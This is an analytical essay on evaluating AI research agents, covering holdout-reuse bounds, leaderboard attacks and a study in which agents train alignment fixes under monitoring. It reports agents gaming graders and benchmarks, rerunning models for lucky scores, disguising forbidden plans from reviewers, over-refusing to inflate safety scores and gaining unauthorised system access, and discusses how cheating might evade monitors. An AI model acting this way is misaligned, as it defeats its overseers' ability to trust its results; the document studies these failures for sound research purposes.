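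LLM judgements of novelty are similarly fragile. Ai2's *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* reports that small changes to the evaluation set-up can produce very different verdicts. Agents may also be getting better at pleasing such judges. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) gives his impression that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at pursuing what an AI grader rates highly, which may not be what the user wanted.

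Low scores on TASTE do not prove that models have poor judgement. The labels are researchers' opinions, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which was better, so a model with better judgement than the researchers would lose marks for disagreeing with them. A reader commenting on *TASTE* also objects that both people and models had too little time. The reader estimates that people had about ten minutes per proposal, which matches the paper's schedule of 150 minutes for 15 proposals.

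Models do much better when experiments can settle the question. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed and interpreted experiments on eight machine-learning problems while a separate agent wrote the code. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human expert on each task (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). But the researchers chose the problems, and each had a measurable result, so a model could excel without being able to tell whether a problem was worth solving.

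### Two papers that expert reviewers rejected

Experts who know a question well may be the best graders available for open-ended work. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents research questions from two unpublished papers, with no metric to optimise, and asked the researchers who wrote those papers to review the results like conference submissions. They call this a shadow evaluation. The agent can't look up the findings, and the reviewers have spent months on the same question.

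One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how to detect when a model for tables of numbers receives data unlike the data it usually handles. The agents, running Claude Opus 4.8, had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus computing power for experiments. On a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), the reviewers gave the personas paper a 2 and the other a 1.

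The reviewers found the agents' initial hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But the agents abandoned them after small tests, often on artificial or hand-picked data, and wrote papers claiming negative results that the evidence did not support. One agent tried a handful of signals from inside a model and concluded that no useful signal existed. Both papers were so dense that the reviewers struggled to work out what the agents had found.

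The agents had access to AI reviewers throughout. One reviewer, a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. It raised many of the problems that the human experts later identified, but it listed them among minor complaints and usually called the paper a weak reject. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. When a more lenient AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, both agents gave that verdict too much weight and cited it in their final reports, which is another way of keeping the best of several scores.

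Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether the AI reviewers recognise quality, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well. The human reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers and might have favoured their own approach. Two papers are too few to show much about how often agents fail, but a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had many of the same faults.

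They found no significant reward hacking, which they define as hiding or misrepresenting results to make a paper more convincing. Instead, the agents tended to give up attractive claims when the evidence went against them. Arcadia's blog-post agents behaved very differently, perhaps because they had a leaderboard to climb, though the tasks differed in many other ways. Careful grading by experts takes days per paper, so it can't provide feedback on hundreds of submissions.

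### When ten findings share one mistake

Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy ones, where reasonable experts may disagree about whether an answer is good. They worry most about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong, such as deciding whether a set of experiments shows that an AI system is safe. If agents learn from people's approval of such work, the errors that remain will tend to be the ones people don't notice.

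In one of the paper's examples, an agent writes ten papers, each with evidence that the agent's successor is not scheming (secretly pursuing a goal of its own). All ten rely on the same theory of how models behave. Each paper may be sound given that theory, but if the theory is wrong, all ten fail together, even if the agent isn't sabotaging anything.

Suppose an assessor starts with a 20% probability that the successor is scheming. Suppose also that a safe system would certainly pass each of ten independent tests, while a scheming one would have a 50% chance of passing each. If the system passes all ten, the probability that it is scheming falls to about 1 in 4,000.

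Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case a scheming system would pass every test. After ten passes, the probability of scheming is about 1 in 40, a hundred times higher. Further tests based on the same theory would hardly reduce it.

Human researchers share assumptions, but Bowkis and colleagues expect this problem to be worse with agents, because copies of one model have the same training and the same blind spots. Agents also produce more work than people can read, and make mistakes that a human reviewer might not think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file `scheming_test.py`, which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. If agents also invent the metrics, as they did in Arcadia's backdoor run, a flaw in a metric will affect every result that depends on it. The paper does not measure how correlated agents' errors are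 in practice.

One reply is to automate the well-measured problems first. frmsaul (2026) argues in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* that tasks with an easily checked numerical result, such as making a model harder to trick into breaking its rules, suit even agents that nobody fully trusts. People would then have more time to work out what could go wrong, design new metrics and interpret surprising results. frmsaul accepts that this would not automate all safety research, since people still have to decide which metrics matter. frmsaul also accepts that some questions are hard to quantify, including whether a technique will keep working on more capable models.

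This order seems sensible, and it avoids asking agents for the judgements they are worst at. It helps less if numerical scores also need close supervision. Arcadia's concept-teaching task had a numerical metric and held-out data, and the researcher still missed the agent that was exploiting noise. Bowkis and colleagues point out that tasks that seem clear-cut also contain many small judgements. For instance, an agent searching for a model's weaknesses has to decide which behaviours to look for and how to interpret what it finds, and those choices affect how much its final count of failures means.

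## Does limiting the feedback protect a hidden test set?

Limiting the feedback can keep scores on a hidden test close to the truth, but it also hinders honest research somewhat. It doesn't prevent shortcuts or fix a grader that measures the wrong thing.

### A limit from counting replies

Suppose a grader sends an agent B bits of information in total, where one bit is a single yes-or-no reply. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the score of the agent's final submission on n hidden items differs from its true value by at most

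$$\sqrt{\frac{B\ln 2+\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With δ = 0.05 and 1,000 items, ten one-bit replies give a margin of about 7 percentage points. A score rounded to a whole percentage carries nearly seven bits, and ten such scores give a margin of about 16 points.

The argument behind this bound goes back to *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015). Suppose the agent is deterministic, so the same replies always lead to the same final submission. B bits can form at most $2^B$ sequences of replies, so the agent can reach at most $2^B$ final submissions. The set of possible submissions depends only on how the agent works, so it is fixed before the test items are drawn, and the ordinary bound for k methods fixed in advance applies with $k = 2^B$. Setting that bound equal to δ and solving for the error gives the formula. If the agent makes random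 choices, the argument holds for each possible outcome of those choices, and therefore for the agent as a whole.

The bound for fixed methods needs independent items, because lucky and unlucky items then tend to cancel out. A thousand brain recordings from seven people would give much less protection than a thousand independent recordings. The bound also needs scores with a limited range. If each item scores between 0 and 1, no single item can move the average of 1,000 by more than 0.1 percentage points. Log-loss has no upper limit, so one confident mistake can dominate the average, and the formula doesn't apply.

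The bound also holds only if the replies are the agent's only source of information about the test items. Bertran and colleagues point out that it does not cover a model that memorised some of the items during training.

### Budgets, rounding and delays

The table applies the formula to several ways of grading 1,000 items.

| What the agent receives | Bits | Margin | Cost to an honest researcher |
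|---|---|---|---|
| No score until it has made its final choice | 0 | 4 points | No warning of a misread task or a broken file |
| Ten pass-or-fail replies | 10 | 7 points | Few ideas tested, and a near miss looks like a disaster |
| Ten scores in whole percentages | 67 | 16 points | Few ideas tested, and small gains are invisible |
| Ten exact scores | 100 | 19 points | Few ideas tested |
| Up to 150 pass-or-fail replies, ending at the seventh improvement | 34 | 12 points | The run may end while the agent is still improving |
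| 150 pass-or-fail replies | 150 | 23 points | No measure of how large a gain was |
| 150 exact scores | About 1,500 | 72 points | None |

These margins are worst cases, and most agents will overfit far less. The 4 points in the first row are ordinary sampling error.

Rounding to whole percentages removes only about a third of the bits in a score, and the boosting attack still works. But an honest researcher loses little useful information, since many differences of less than a point on 1,000 items are noise.

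A tight limit on submissions hinders research more. An agent with 150 ideas and ten submissions has to use its own data to choose which ideas to submit. Toledo and colleagues' agents won more Kaggle medals when test scores guided their search, though part of that gain was luck. Losing that guidance could do more harm to agents without labelled data of their own, such as those in Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment. In that experiment, only a cap of about ten submissions seemed to suppress cheating.

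An agent that changes one yes-or-no prediction at a time learns one answer per submission, whether the grader returns exact scores or reports only if the submission beat the best so far. With only these pass-or-fail replies, the agent still gains about 7 points from 150 submissions. Ending the run at the seventh improvement would limit the gain to 0.6 points, because the first submission counts as an improvement and each of the other six adds one correct answer.

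Delaying the scores helps only if the agent commits to its final submission before it sees them. The boosting attack can send all its random lists at once and use the scores only to build the last one, so releasing scores every evening would not stop it. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026) describes a stricter form of delay. An agent had a fixed number of experiments to search for ways to combine economic forecasts, and the researchers built the final test from 2017 to 2025 data after the search had ended. An agent with internet access could still have found such data, so the researchers suggest cutting off access during the search.

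Separate feedback budgets offer less protection when agents share what they learn. If nine agents get ten one-bit replies each and share them, any agent can use all 90 bits, and the margin rises from 7 points to 18. If the agents can't communicate and the evaluator picks the best of their nine final submissions, the margin is only about 8 points, but the agents can't build on one another's findings. A shared budget of ten replies would keep the margin at 7 points but leave each agent with about one submission.

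### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder to allow many submissions while revealing little about most of them. It announces a new score only if a submission beats the last announced score by a set margin, and it rounds the new score to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. Here are five submissions with a margin of two points:

| Submission | Score on the hidden test | Score it had to beat | Announced score |
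|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.3 | None | 70 |
| 2 | 71.4 | 72 | 70 |
| 3 | 72.9 | 72 | 72 |
| 4 | 73.8 | 74 | 72 |
| 5 | 75.2 | 74 | 76 |

After the second submission, the agent can't tell whether it scored 71.4 or 30. Changing one answer at a time is useless here, because each answer on a 1,000-item test moves the score by only 0.1 points.

Blum and Hardt prove that, for a suitable margin and k submissions on n items, the announced score stays close to the true accuracy of the best submission so far. With high probability, the error is at most of order

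$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

As above, the proof counts the possible sequences of replies. With a two-point margin, the announced score can rise at most about 50 times, so there are far fewer possible sequences than with exact scores. The number of submissions, $k$, appears only inside a logarithm in the error bound, whereas with exact scores the error can grow as $\sqrt{k/n}$.

The Ladder's guarantee is weak on small tests. For 150 submissions, 1,000 items and a two-point margin, the proof allows an error of more than 50 points. The Ladder did better than this in Blum and Hardt's simulated boosting attack, which gave its scores only a small bias. The attacker learns almost nothing about submissions that don't beat the best score so far, and each new best is harder to beat. Even without a margin, 150 random submissions would produce only five or six new bests.

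A fixed margin is hard to choose in advance, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that calculates the margin from the submissions. It estimates how much the difference between the new submission and the previous best would typically vary by chance, and requires a gain larger than that. If one program is right and the other wrong on 5% of 1,000 items, the margin is about 0.7 points. A change with a true gain of one point would pass about two times in three, and a change with no true gain about one time in six. With a fixed two-point margin, the change with no true gain would almost never pass, but the real improvement would pass only about one time in twelve.

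Small gains can add up until they cross the margin, but only if the agent keeps them. A hill-climbing agent that undoes every change that brings no new score would discard four real half-point improvements in a row.

Blum and Hardt reran a Kaggle photo-quality contest with the self-adjusting version, using 1,785 real submissions. The rankings were nearly the same as those from Kaggle's own system, with only a few places exchanged in the top ten. That contest had 3,600 public items, and little overfitting had occurred in the original contest.

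### Small tests and separate scores

In 2016, Chaibub Neto and colleagues found an attack that defeats the Ladder on small tests. It builds a prediction model one measurement at a time:

1. Submit a separate model for each available measurement.
2. Find the last submission that changed the announced score, and keep its measurement.
3. Submit models that combine the kept measurement with each of the others.
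4. Repeat, adding one measurement per round.

A test of this attack used simulated data with 120 cases, about 40 of them on the leaderboard, and 1,000 measurements per case, none of which could truly predict the outcome. After ten rounds and nearly 10,000 submissions, the announced error had fallen to about 0.4. On new cases, the attacker's model could expect an error of about 1, roughly the same as always predicting the average outcome.

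The Ladder failed because the attacker learns from every new record which measurement happens to fit the hidden answers. With only 40 cases, some measurements fit well enough by chance to exceed the margin. A stricter margin reduced the overfitting but did not eliminate it.

Their repair, LadderBoot, adds noise to the announced score. It draws several random samples of the leaderboard items, each the same size as the original set and with repeats allowed, and announces the submission's average score across them. For a submission with 70% accuracy on 1,000 items, averaging ten samples adds about half a point of noise, and averaging a thousand adds about 0.05 points. In the simulation, ten samples hid the records well enough to hinder the attack, but a hundred or a thousand did not.

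An attacker can remove the noise by submitting the same model many times and averaging the scores. Chaibub Neto and colleagues suggest rejecting identical submissions, but an agent can evade that check by making a trivial change each time. LadderBoot therefore still needs a submission budget. Chaibub Neto and colleagues also suggest that a contest that now allows three submissions might safely allow 30 or 300 with one of these methods, but they give no proof for those numbers.

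Reporting several scores at once also weakens the Ladder's protection. Allouah and Duchi studied this with saved results from four language-model benchmarks in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026). One grader announced only new records in the overall score. The other announced a submission's separate task scores unless an earlier submission was at least as good on every task and better on one. The attack submitted thousands of random rules for choosing which of two models should answer each question, then took a majority vote among the rules that had earned an announcement.

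They counted how often the final combination ranked first on the reused items but not on held-out ones. This happened in 48.5% of trials with the overall score and 95.2% with separate task scores. When they required an improvement of more than half a point on one of the benchmarks, the rates were 8.4% and 66.8%. Larger margins reduced the rates further but could also withhold genuine improvements.

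When submissions are judged on several scores, more of them can be the best on at least one, so more are announced. This matters for alignment research, where Chen and colleagues' agents received a separate result for every benchmark. But the attack took 2,048 submissions on one benchmark and 32,768 on the others, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem arises in ordinary development.

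### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues designed a different mechanism, Thresholdout. It compares a submission's score on the training data, which the agent can compute itself, with its score on the hidden holdout data. If the two differ by less than a threshold, the grader returns the training score, so the agent learns only that it has not overfitted. Otherwise, the grader returns the holdout score with random noise and deducts one from a fixed budget. The grader also adds noise to the threshold, so the agent learns little from borderline cases.

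Suppose the threshold is two points. If a method scores 81% in training and 80.2% on the holdout data, the grader will usually return 81%. If a method scores 90% in training but 78% on the holdout data, the grader returns a score near 78% and uses one unit of the budget. The grader stops returning scores once the budget is gone.

An honest researcher whose methods generalise well can ask very many questions, because only questions that reveal overfitting use up the budget. In theory, the total number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as the number that reveal overfitting grows no faster than the square of that size. But even with a budget of only ten and noise that averages one point, the simplest version of the guarantee needs 40,000 holdout items to keep the error on any one question below five points with 95% probability.

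Thresholdout also works poorly with some methods. Large neural networks often fit their training data almost perfectly, so the gap between training and holdout scores would exceed the threshold on nearly every submission and use up the budget. An agent could avoid this by comparing the holdout score with a score on its own validation data, but that validation score would gradually become less accurate as the agent tuned against it.

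### Tests with language-model agents

Two 2026 experiments tested limited feedback with language models. Bertran and colleagues repeated their eight tasks with a one-bit version of the Ladder, which told agents only whether a submission had beaten the previous best. This version had no margin and ended a run after 50 submissions or seven improvements. On all eight tasks, these agents matched or slightly exceeded the holdout performance of agents that saw full scores.

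The agents with full scores hadn't overfitted either, so this experiment can't show that one-bit replies prevent overfitting. It does show that these agents did almost as well with one-bit replies as with full scores. Bertran and colleagues suggest that the agents mostly chose between quite different strategies, whose effects were large enough to detect without a precise score. The one-bit replies also allowed valid margins of error for the results. On the five classification tasks, these margins ranged from about 0.6 to 2.5 points, and the actual gaps between validation and holdout scores were at most 1.9 points.

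*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng et al., 2026) tested a grading method called REUSE. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, proposed up to eight changes per round to a program that classifies forest types, for 200 rounds. The grader reported only which change it had accepted, if any. It tested each change against the current program and divided an overall allowance for error among all the sequences of decisions that could have occurred. The table compares REUSE with other rules over 30 runs, using 2,000 hidden items. A false acceptance is an accepted change that brought no gain on a separate set of 50,000 items.

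| Rule for accepting a change | Accepted per run | False acceptances in all runs | Final true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score, if it beats the current program | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 points |
| Separate test of each change, at the 5% level | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 points |
| Same test, with the 5% split evenly over all possible comparisons | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 points |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 points |

REUSE probably beat the even split because it uses more of its error allowance in early rounds, when large gains are still available. With a 5% overall chance of error and two programs that differ on a tenth of the items, the smallest gain it can reliably detect rises from about 2.7 points in the first round to about 6.3 points by round 200, after three acceptances.

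The simplest rule wrongly accepted many changes but finished with the same true gain, so the mistakes did little lasting harm. REUSE makes each accepted change more trustworthy, which matters most to someone who wants to know which changes worked. REUSE could provide so little feedback because the model also received feedback from 20,000 development examples. An agent without such data would have had much less to guide it.

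No published experiment appears to have tested the reusable holdout, or the original Ladder with its margin, on language-model agents. Both 2026 experiments used at least 2,000 hidden items and agents that showed no sign of trying to recover the answers. These mechanisms remain untested on a few hundred items against an agent that probes the scorer.

### Shortcuts and wrong measures

Even an agent that receives no feedback from the final test can rely on a shortcut. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) had three advanced models speed up small GPU programs. The models received detailed timings for some settings. Gallego measured one held-out setting only after the search had ended and never showed the models the result. Of 53 programs that were at least 5% faster on the settings the models could see, 16 had no comparable gain on the held-out setting. Two of those 16 fell short because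 the hardware was already close to its limit, not because of a shortcut.

Many of the others had special code for the measured settings. In one task, the parameter d was 2 in every measured case. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a fast path for d = 2, which made the program about eight times faster on those cases. With d = 3, the program was 10% slower than the original.

Replacing the timings with one-bit replies would not have prevented this, since an agent with an eightfold gain only needs to be told that its program is faster. The information bound would also have held, because the program really was eight times faster on new cases with d = 2.

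Limiting feedback also doesn't stop the task description from revealing information about the hidden test. Three of Gallego's descriptions accidentally named the held-out setting, and some models wrote special code for it in programs that passed the final check. When Gallego removed the names and repeated the searches, the models no longer wrote that code.

A badly chosen measure causes the same problem. Suppose a sycophancy test gives full marks whenever a model disagrees with the user. An agent could guess this scoring rule from the test's description and train a model to contradict everyone, including users who are right. The agent would need only one submission, and its high score would be accurate, because the model would contradict users just as reliably on new questions.

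## Do fresh tests, isolation and monitoring catch what a hidden score misses?

Fresh tests, isolation and monitoring catch much of what a hidden score misses. Tests that the agents did not optimise for can expose a result that won by luck or a trick that works on only one benchmark, and isolation keeps agents from accessing the answers. These defences are weaker against small side effects, flaws that several tests share, and cheating that an agent doesn't write about in its reasoning.

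The August 2026 study by Chen and colleagues, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, combined more of these defences than any other experiment covered so far. Chen and colleagues had earlier given it a broader title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Each team of five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, tried to train one of ten faults out of a small open model. The faults included sycophancy, deception, and prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing.

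### The layers of protection

1. Agents submit the weights of a trained model, not a list of answers.
2. The evaluator combines scores from three to five benchmarks for each fault.
3. It also runs a further benchmark that the agents cannot identify. They know only that such a test exists.
4. It disqualifies a method if the model gets much worse at general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions.
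5. The held-out data belong to a separate user account, and the operating system stops the agents from reading them.
6. Before training, a monitoring model reads the code. It rejects methods that use benchmark data, or training text from the agent itself or a larger model.
7. The agent describes its method in a short paper before training, and the system freezes the text. A second monitor checks the paper against the code.

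The benchmarks are public and the agents could search the web, so file permissions can't stop an agent from training on similar questions, and the code monitor has to catch it. Freezing the paper stops an agent from inventing a new explanation once it has seen the result, but it doesn't prevent selection, because someone still picks the highest score from about 150 frozen papers.

### Why improving one benchmark earns nothing

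The overall score is the geometric mean of the fractions of the gap closed. With two benchmarks and fractions $c_1$ and $c_2$, this is $\sqrt{c_1c_2}$.

| Method | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improves both | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Improves mainly one | 80% | 5% | 42.5% | 20% |
| Improves only one | 80% | 0% | 40% | 0% |

An ordinary average would rate the three methods almost equally. In one sycophancy run, the best method closed 41.0% of the gap on one benchmark but only 1.5% on another, and scored 6.0% overall.

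The geometric mean is very sensitive to noise near zero. The benchmarks had about 200 items on average. Suppose the untrained model scores 50% on the second benchmark and the method has no real effect there. One standard error is then about 3.5 percentage points, or 7% of the gap. If chance raises the new score by that amount, the geometric mean for the method in the bottom row jumps from 0% to 24%. An agent that keeps its best scores will tend to keep such lucky results, which is a good reason to have a test it can't use for selection.

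### Gains on tests the agents did not optimise

The best methods closed between 26% (sycophancy) and 96% (reward hacking) of the gap. For each of the ten faults, the top method on the leaderboard also beat the untrained model on the unidentified benchmark. If none of the methods had any effect there, the chance of all ten doing so would be about 1 in 1,000. But a method could beat the untrained model and still lose most of its gain.

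The extra benchmarks also varied in how closely they resembled the ones the agents optimised. The test for power seeking used different games from the same collection, while the test for prompt injection used a different kind of task, in which the model used tools. Chen and colleagues required every extra benchmark to test the same cause of the fault, so a method that stops a model from lying under pressure could pass even if the model still lies when instructed to.

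Chen and colleagues then reran the chosen methods on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The gains persisted, so they are unlikely to have depended on one lucky training run or a peculiarity of one small model. But the larger models still had at most 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the models companies deploy.

The last test was Petri, an open-source auditing tool. One model invents a scenario and talks to the model under test, and a judge rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 (safest) to 10. The chosen methods improved the score on almost every fault, in conversations of one, three and five turns. For two faults, Chen and colleagues also audited methods from lower down the leaderboard:

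| Method | Petri score for deception | Petri score for prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Bottom of the leaderboard | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Around the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all the improvement came between the bottom and the middle. Overfitting would produce this pattern, since the agents would keep raising their benchmark scores after the real gains had stopped. But small models trained for half an hour may be unable to get much safer, and four methods per fault are too few to rule out slow, steady gains.

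The winning deception method closed 82% of the gap on its benchmarks but moved the Petri score only 28% of the way from 7.5 to 1. For prompt injection, the figures were 79% on the benchmarks and 86% on Petri. The scales aren't strictly comparable, because Petri's judge rates the worst moment of a conversation. Still, a reader who saw only the benchmark scores would think both faults had been fixed about equally well.

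In two further runs, agents could train only methods that a model judge considered novel. On sycophancy, this raised the winner's benchmark score from 23% to 34%, but its Petri score worsened until it was barely better than the untrained model's. On power seeking, the benchmark score stayed at 41% while the model became much safer under Petri.

### Optimising a single benchmark

Chen and colleagues argue that an agent cannot overfit a benchmark if it submits a model and never sees the test items. That is too strong, as one of their own experiments shows. They had a team optimise a single prompt-injection benchmark and then tested its best method on others:

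| Benchmark | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Open Prompt Injection, which the team optimised | 70.9% |
| Tensor Trust, extraction | −11.9% |
| Tensor Trust, hijacking | 2.0% |
| InjecAgent | 69.4% |

The team hadn't memorised any items. Its method worked on one style of attack and failed on another, so fresh items in the first style would not have exposed the problem.

InjecAgent was the unidentified benchmark in the main experiment, and the method would have appeared to generalise almost perfectly if it had been tested only there. The two benchmarks may be more alike than their formats suggest, for example if both hide the attack in material that the model has to process. One extra benchmark is therefore a weak check, however carefully the evaluator hides it.

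A larger experiment on jailbreaks, which are disguised harmful requests, had a similar result. Three teams, each with eight agents, optimised for different benchmarks. Each team's winner improved on its own benchmark, but its average score on three others changed by at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Optimising a single benchmark also rewarded models for refusing everything. Chen and colleagues used a separate check to reject models that refused harmless requests. On one benchmark, methods that failed this check closed 95.2% of the gap, while those that passed closed 43.1%. The worst models complied with only 6% of harmless requests.

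### How much selection inflates the results

The winning score for each fault is usually the best of 150 or more. Suppose all the methods for a fault truly close 60% of the gap on three benchmarks of 200 items, starting from 40% accuracy. If their errors are independent, the best of 150 will appear to close about 68%. If they truly close only 20%, starting from 50% accuracy, the best will appear to close about 30%. Luck can't explain the 82% for deception, but it could account for a noticeable part of the 26% for sycophancy. It probably inflated the actual scores less than these estimates suggest, because the agents' methods resembled one another. On sycophancy, 98% of them used the same published technique.

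Choosing which methods to test further adds a smaller bias. Chen and colleagues took the top three methods on a leaderboard and chose the one with the best score on the unidentified benchmark. If all three were equally good, the best score would be too high by about 0.85 standard errors, or 3 points on 200 items. They avoided this bias in their headline result by reporting the leaderboard's top method. The test on larger models is slightly less independent than the Petri audit, because it reused the benchmark on which they chose the method.

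Selection matters more in the comparison with people. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults for which people submitted ideas. The 28 experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours to write each idea, but they never saw a score, so they had no chance to correct their ideas. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero.

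The agents needed feedback too. On six of the seven faults, they took between 2.8 and 14.5 hours to pass the best human idea. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. A fairer test would let people revise their methods after each score.

### Losses that the capability check missed

In the study's detailed results, the fixes lowered scores on some capability tests, although Anthropic reports in its summary that they did not degrade capabilities. Scores on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell for all ten reported methods, including drops of 9.5 to 12.0 points for five of the faults. The reported method for reward hacking also lowered scores on school mathematics by 10 points.

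All of these methods passed because the check is lenient. It uses 200 or 300 questions per benchmark, so each score has a margin of roughly six points either way. A method fails only if its whole interval lies below the untrained model's, which requires a drop of about 11 to 13 points. Any one of the IFEval losses could be noise, but noise is unlikely to explain a loss in all ten cases.

Comparing the two models question by question would detect smaller losses without extra testing. If the trained and untrained models differ on a fifth of 200 questions, the standard deviation of the difference between their scores is about 3.2 points, so a drop of just over 6 points would be detectable. The check would still miss losses in abilities it doesn't test, such as writing or translation.

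### When agents optimise the audit itself

Petri was a useful final test in the main experiment because the agents weren't optimising for it. Chen and colleagues also ran week-long searches in which Petri provided the score. Twelve agents at a time trained a model with 32 or 72 billion parameters to reduce ten kinds of harm at once. The researchers expected agents to discover that refusing more makes a model look safer, so they added a check for whether the model refused harmless requests. Other checks looked for incoherent answers and for signs that the model recognised it was being audited.

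On the smaller model, the best submission that passed every check scored 21.6 and the best rejected one scored 48.0. Excessive refusal contributed to 69 of the 73 rejections. On the larger model, it contributed to 84 of the 90 rejections, and the four highest-scoring submissions had also become worse at school mathematics.

The winners nearly failed. The evaluator rejected a model only if the entire margin of error around its refusal score was above a limit. For the larger model, the limit was 1.005 on a scale from 1 to 10, and the low end of the winner's margin of error was 1.004. A search for the highest score among submissions that pass tends to end at the edge of what the check allows, and some submissions will pass by luck.

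In the study's most ambitious result, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, and closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released version. The same caution applies to the 65%, which is a validation score because Sonnet 5 was optimising for that audit and had tried more than 50 solutions.

Even as an untouched final test, Petri is only a proxy for behaviour in real use. In the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both the auditor and the judge, and another Claude model designed the methods. If Claude models share a blind spot about what counts as deception, the method and the audit may miss the same behaviour.

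### What a count of 39 cheating attempts means

After the runs, Chen and colleagues searched all 1,601 transcripts for cheating, including the agents' written reasoning. A monitor divided each transcript into chunks, rated each chunk's suspiciousness from 1 to 5, and flagged the transcript if any chunk scored 4 or more. Claude Opus 4.8 then read the flagged transcripts in full. It confirmed cheating attempts in 39 of them, or 2.4%, and some attempts involved more than one kind of cheating:

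- In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score. One agent called this "a lottery on a fixed-quality model".
- In 10, it wrote training data that copied a benchmark's format.
- In 8, it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer.

Only one attempt reached the top three of a leaderboard, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked well. None of the methods the study reports came from a detected attempt.

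The monitor caught 39 attempts, but the number it missed is unknown. If it catches 80% of attempts, there were about 49 in total, and if it catches 10%, there were about 390. A test with planted cheats could narrow this range, but Chen and colleagues report none. If a monitor caught all of 50 planted cheats, one could be 95% confident that it catches at least 94% of similar cheats, though this wouldn't cover methods nobody had thought to plant.

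Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning. The quotation about the lottery supports this. But an agent that retrained a method with trivial changes and wrote nothing about luck would look much like an honest researcher checking a result. Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and Anthropic warns that future models may be harder to monitor.

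Monitoring can also fail because nobody searches the right records. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. It found them by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed a set of relevant transcripts that turned out to contain a fourth incident. Having people read everything isn't a reliable alternative. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, by Arcadia Impact's team, reports that researchers often form wrong impressions from agents' logs.

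### Four ways to check a finished method

A sealed final test uses held-back items from the same source as the development test, and the evaluator opens it only after the choice of method is final. The evaluator can also write new items, repeat the training, or try the method on a different dataset or model, and each of these checks detects different problems.

| Check | What it can detect | Main cost | How often it can be reused |
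|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed final test | Lucky winners and extracted answers | Items that nobody can use in development | Once, for methods fixed beforehand |
| Newly generated items | Lucky winners, extracted answers and memorised items | Writing and checking the items | Repeatedly, until agents adapt to how the items are made |
| Independent reruns | Lucky training runs and missing steps | A training run for each repeat | Freely, if the number of repeats is fixed beforehand |
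| Transfer test | Methods that depend on one dataset or model | New data or larger models | A few times, because each choice based on it weakens it |

A sealed test can cover several finalists at once, provided they are all final before anyone sees a score. With 200 items, the bound for methods fixed in advance gives a margin of error of about 10 points for one method and 12 for ten. But a sealed test can't expose a shortcut. A sealed set of Open Prompt Injection items, for example, would have given the single-benchmark method a high score.

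Generating new items avoids using up a test, but each batch may be easier or harder than the last. If a batch is three points easier, every method will seem to improve, so the evaluator has to rescore the untrained model on the same items. New items also don't fix a bad scoring rule. In the week-long Petri searches, the judge rated refusals as safe, so refusing more raised the score and would have raised it in any new conversation.

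Reruns in this study needed little computing time or money. Retraining one method ten times would take about five hours on one graphics processor. Repeating a whole search with five agents for 48 hours would cost about $960 in model use, at the study's rate of $4 per agent per hour, plus the cost of the processors. Whole searches can give very different results. When Chen and colleagues removed parts of their set-up to see which mattered, results varied more between repeated runs of the same condition than between conditions, even though one difference between conditions was almost nine percentage points. Results on deception were steadier, averaging 85% over several runs compared with 82% in the main run.

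A rerun on the same benchmark cannot show that the benchmark is misleading. If the same model does the rerun, it is also less independent than it looks, because of the shared blind spots that Bowkis and colleagues describe. A different model, or a person working only from the frozen description, would better test whether the method works as described.

Of the four, only transfer tests can expose a shortcut built into the original data, but they are also the hardest to interpret. When a method does worse on a new task, as Anthropic's best method from April 2026 did on code, it may be overfitted or less suited to that task. Testing on several datasets helps distinguish these explanations, as it did when the single-benchmark method passed InjecAgent and failed both Tensor Trust tests.
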